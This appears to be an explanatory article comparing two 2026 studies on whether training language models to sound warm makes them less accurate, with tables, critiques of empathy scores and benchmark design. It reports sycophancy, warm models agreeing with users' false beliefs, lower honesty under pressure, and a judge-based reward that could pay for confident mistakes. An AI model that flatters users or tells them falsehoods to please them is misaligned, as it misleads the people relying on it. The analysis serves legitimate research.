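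The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 4.9 on TriviaQA and about 5 on disinformation. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said many believe he did.

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and others stated a wrong answer as the user's belief. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training. The averages are calculated from the preprint's results.

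| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". In this table, only Qwen comes close to a 30-point loss, and only when a sad user also states a false belief. The paper's main estimate is an average loss of 7.4 points.

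Sadness harmed accuracy the most on average. Both Llama models and Qwen lost much more accuracy on sad questions than on plain ones, but GPT-4o and Mistral lost less.

The evidence that warm training increases sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, is also weaker than it first looks. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', but it was also higher when users stated no false belief. In prompts where users expressed no feelings, a false belief lowered accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in the original models and 6.7 points in the warm ones. Warm training therefore made the models somewhat easier to mislead, but most of the 11-point difference reflects a general loss of accuracy.

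### What the first team ruled out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

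The most important control was cold fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. On plain questions, the cold version of Qwen lost only 1.2 points, and the larger Llama gained 7.1. The researchers apparently made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, any factual errors GPT-4o introduced in the warm replies would probably also be in the cold data, so they can't easily explain the difference between the warm and cold models.

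*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds a cold GPT-4o, which did about as well as the original model, and drops "empathetic" from the title. It defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, such as friendliness and trustworthiness. A reply can give that impression while misunderstanding the user, so this is not a definition of empathy.

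### Why a warmth score may miss empathy

Shi and colleagues call SocioT Warmth a shallow proxy for empathy. They used it to score eight short replies. "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a reply that called the situation tough, said sorry and offered to listen scored 0.091, the lowest of the eight. The score seems to fall as replies get longer, regardless of content.

This could have affected the first study, because shorter answers from the warm models might have scored higher for being short. However, Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and the raters found the fine-tuned models' outputs warmer than the originals'. The models therefore probably did become warmer, but this doesn't show that they understood users better.

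To find better ways to score empathy, Shi and colleagues trained four evaluators on about 45,000 rated texts, including material from EmpatheticDialogues and SENSE-7. One sorts replies into five levels, and the other three predict a number. The researchers also used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judges, making six evaluators in all.

### Pairs that differ in empathy

They tested the evaluators on the new Empathy Preference Benchmark. It has everyday questions, such as ones about grief or work stress, and verifiable questions with known answers. GPT-4o wrote an empathetic and a non-empathetic reply to each question, with similar length and practical content. They gave it the correct answers to the verifiable questions so that the replies wouldn't differ in accuracy. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, also wrote a short neutral reply.

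In one example, someone has packed all their forks before a move and can't eat their takeaway. Both longer replies suggest chopsticks, a neighbour or a shop. The empathetic one says it understands the frustration and ends "Don't be too hard on yourself." The other begins "These things happen to everyone." A reader could easily take that as comfort too, so the intended difference in empathy is small. The replies are also only roughly matched in length, with 49 words in the empathetic one and 68 in the other.

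Each reply received three to five human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues labelled the reply with the higher median rating as the more empathetic of the pair. For example, if one reply received 3, 4 and 4, and the other received 2, 3 and 3, the medians would be 4 and 3, so the first would be labelled more empathetic.

Recording only how raters order the replies helps when they use a scale differently. Suppose a strict rater gives the colder reply 2 and the warmer reply 3, while a generous rater gives them 4 and 5. Both raters find the warmer reply more empathetic. The order preserves that agreement, while average scores also depend on how strict each rater is.

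The benchmark loses part of this advantage because nobody rated two replies to the same question. Shi and colleagues designed it this way to keep people from comparing the versions directly. If a strict rater gives the warmer reply a 3 and a generous rater gives the colder one a 4, the label puts the two replies in the wrong order.

Using several raters helps, but not as much as having the same people rate both replies. Suppose the warmer reply is truly half a point better, and ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 from differences in raters' strictness and 0.6 from their other inconsistencies. Averages from four people who rated both replies would rank the warmer one higher about 88% of the time, compared with about 76% if a separate group of four rated each reply. Some apparent mistakes by the evaluators may therefore be mistakes in the human labels.

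### How well the evaluators agreed with people

Shi and colleagues compared the empathetic reply with the non-empathetic one (the matched pair) and then with the short neutral one. Judging from the percentages, they used about 200 everyday and 100 verifiable questions. The table shows agreement with the human order.

| Evaluator | Matched pairs | Against short neutral reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
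| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| Number, trained also on ranked replies | 58.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Number | 58.3% | 97.0% | 77.7% |
| Five levels | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| Number, ranked replies and rescaled scores | 55.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

On average, the six evaluators matched people's choices far more often than the warmth score did. Most of that lead comes from the pairs with short replies, where always picking the longer reply would have matched people's choices almost every time. The warmth score's 11.7% is close to the result of always picking the shorter reply, as its scores for the eight short replies would suggest. The six evaluators' high scores on these pairs therefore don't show that they can distinguish empathy from length.

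The matched pairs are a better test, and the warmth score was only 4 to 10 points behind on them. With about 300 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. On the verifiable questions, the warmth score agreed with people 66% of the time, slightly more often than the weakest trained evaluator. On everyday questions, which are closer to what people bring to a chatbot for comfort, it agreed 43% of the time, while the others ranged from 50% to 54.5%.

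Chance isn't necessarily 50% here, because Shi and colleagues counted near-ties as disagreements. That rule may especially penalize the LLM judges, which rate replies in whole numbers from 1 to 5 and will often give both the same score. Still, none of the six looks accurate enough to replace human raters when the difference in empathy is subtle.

The results show that SocioT Warmth is a poor measure of empathy for replies of different lengths. They are weaker evidence that it measures warmth instead, because the benchmark has no human ratings of warmth. An evaluator that measured only friendliness might also do well on these pairs, since GPT-4o wrote the non-empathetic replies to be colder and more detached. To separate warmth from empathy, a benchmark would need warm replies that reflect a misunderstanding of the person and plain replies that reflect an exact understanding.

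### Factual accuracy and the missing control

The new evaluators score only empathy, so they don't change any of the factual accuracy results. The prompt for the two LLM judges includes an instruction not to confuse empathy with correctness. Shi and colleagues base their argument about accuracy on a separate experiment.

They built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on the original ChatGPT replies and another on the same conversations rewritten with the first team's warmth prompt. If warmth causes the errors, the warm version should do worse than the one trained on the original replies.

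The table shows average scores across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. The empathy score is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o gave the models' answers to mental health questions.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, no-tone | Accuracy, warm | Empathy before training | Empathy, no-tone | Empathy, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 62% | 60% | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
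| Qwen3 8B | 67% | 62% | 61% | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 63% | 54% | 58% | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Both kinds of training reduced accuracy by about 6 points on average. The warm versions scored about a point or more higher for empathy than the no-tone versions, with no consistent further loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence in the reply that a model can sound more empathetic without becoming less accurate. The new evaluators also gave the warm version higher empathy scores than both the untrained model and one whose tone varied with the subject in 17 of 18 comparisons, across three models and six evaluators.

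Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data (long chats) and the tests (mostly single questions). They then trained the three models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. Even with every reply written warmly, no model lost more than 3 points on any of the three factual tests. However, some of the examples came from MedQA's own training questions, so the models had already trained on questions like those in one of the tests.

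The abstract says that warmth "is not the root cause". Three results in the paper make that too strong.

- The first team's warmth instructions also reduced accuracy when Shi and colleagues used them only as a prompt, with no training and therefore no shift in training data. Llama 8B fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. The comparison prompt did tell the model to focus on accuracy, which may explain part of the difference.
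- Warm training on the test-like examples made all three models less honest, by 9 to 23 points, on a test that pressures a model to contradict its own beliefs, for example by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. Training that varied the tone by subject did better in every case.
- The body of the paper concludes that the losses after ShareGPT training reflect "both corpus mismatch and tone choice".

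Warm prompts don't always reduce accuracy, either. In the first team's preprint, a warm prompt raised the larger Llama's accuracy by 4.4 points on plain questions but lowered it by 3.7 points when a sad user stated a false belief.

### Whether the two papers trained comparable models

The two teams trained their models quite differently, so neither result directly overturns the other.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
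|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o | Three, all about 8B |
| ShareGPT conversations | 1,617, read twice | 15,870, read once |
| Learning rate for open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Control training | The same replies made cold | The original replies |
| Factual answers | Free text | Multiple choice or exact match |
| Test of sycophancy | False factual beliefs | Opinions on politics, philosophy and language research |

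Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both teams trained. In the first study, it lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but became less accurate when users added feelings or false beliefs. Shi and colleagues tested emotional wording only on models before training and after training on the test-like examples, and they didn't combine it with false factual beliefs. Their experiments therefore don't test the first study's most worrying result.

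Shi's training also seems to have harmed the models' general abilities more than the first team's did. The DeepSeek model lost 27 points on arithmetic after no-tone training and 23 after warm training, whereas the first team's warm models scored about the same on that test as they had before training. Shi's models were trained on about five times as much text at twice the learning rate, so they had more opportunity to lose skills. The large loss from no-tone training in Shi's experiment doesn't show that the first team's lighter training would have caused one.

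The test format also matters. The first team's warm models mostly did well on multiple-choice questions and made their extra errors in free text. A model choosing between A and B has little opportunity to soften a correction to please someone, so Shi's comparison could have missed an effect that appears only when a model writes its own answer.

Both control conditions are imperfect. Cold replies are direct and concise, which may itself help with factual questions. The larger Llama's 7-point gain suggests that it did, so the gap between warm and cold models may exaggerate the harm from warmth. The no-tone replies were unedited ChatGPT output from 2023 or earlier, while the warm replies had been rewritten. The rewriting may have improved them in other ways, which could hide harm from warmth.

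### Training directly on an empathy score

Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that used an empathy score as a target, which neither dataset of rewritten replies did. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and learns to produce more like those that earn a high reward. A judge model scored whether each answer identified the user's perspective, communicated warmly and addressed an unspoken need. The reward also included a smaller term for general quality and a penalty for very long answers.

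After training, the model's empathy rating on the mental health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29%, and its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. Its scores on TruthfulQA and arithmetic didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points. The TriviaQA drop is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the honesty test has only 125 questions, so a 6-point change could easily be noise.

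The judge assessed accuracy as part of the general quality term but had no correct answers to check against, so a confident mistake could earn as much reward as a correct answer. The experiment also had no comparison model trained with a reward unrelated to empathy, the same kind of omission that Shi and colleagues criticise in the earlier study. Because the experiment used one model and one training run, it gives a reason to measure factual accuracy separately but does not prove that rewarding empathy makes models less accurate.

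### What each side would need to show

Both teams found that fine-tuning on warm ShareGPT replies made models less accurate and raised their scores for warmth or empathy. These findings don't depend on which automatic score is better. The teams disagree about how much of the lost accuracy is due to warmth. The evidence so far suggests that warmth and the training data both contribute, in proportions that vary by model and by what the user says.

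Ibrahim and colleagues may not have had time to answer a paper that appeared only in October 2026. Their cold models partly answer it, because they show that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce accuracy. To show that warmth causes the loss of accuracy, they would need to train no-tone versions of their five models with the same settings and find that the warm versions still make more errors. To extend the claim to empathy, they would also need a version that responds to the user's feelings without the reassurance and familiarity of a close friend.

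Shi and colleagues would need to give their warm and no-tone models the first study's free-text questions, including those from sad users with false beliefs. They would have a much stronger case if both models agreed with the false beliefs equally often. They would also need to explain why cold training did no comparable damage, ideally by training a cold version of their own models. For the benchmark, they could have the same people rate both replies in each pair, in random order and some days apart so that few would remember the first.
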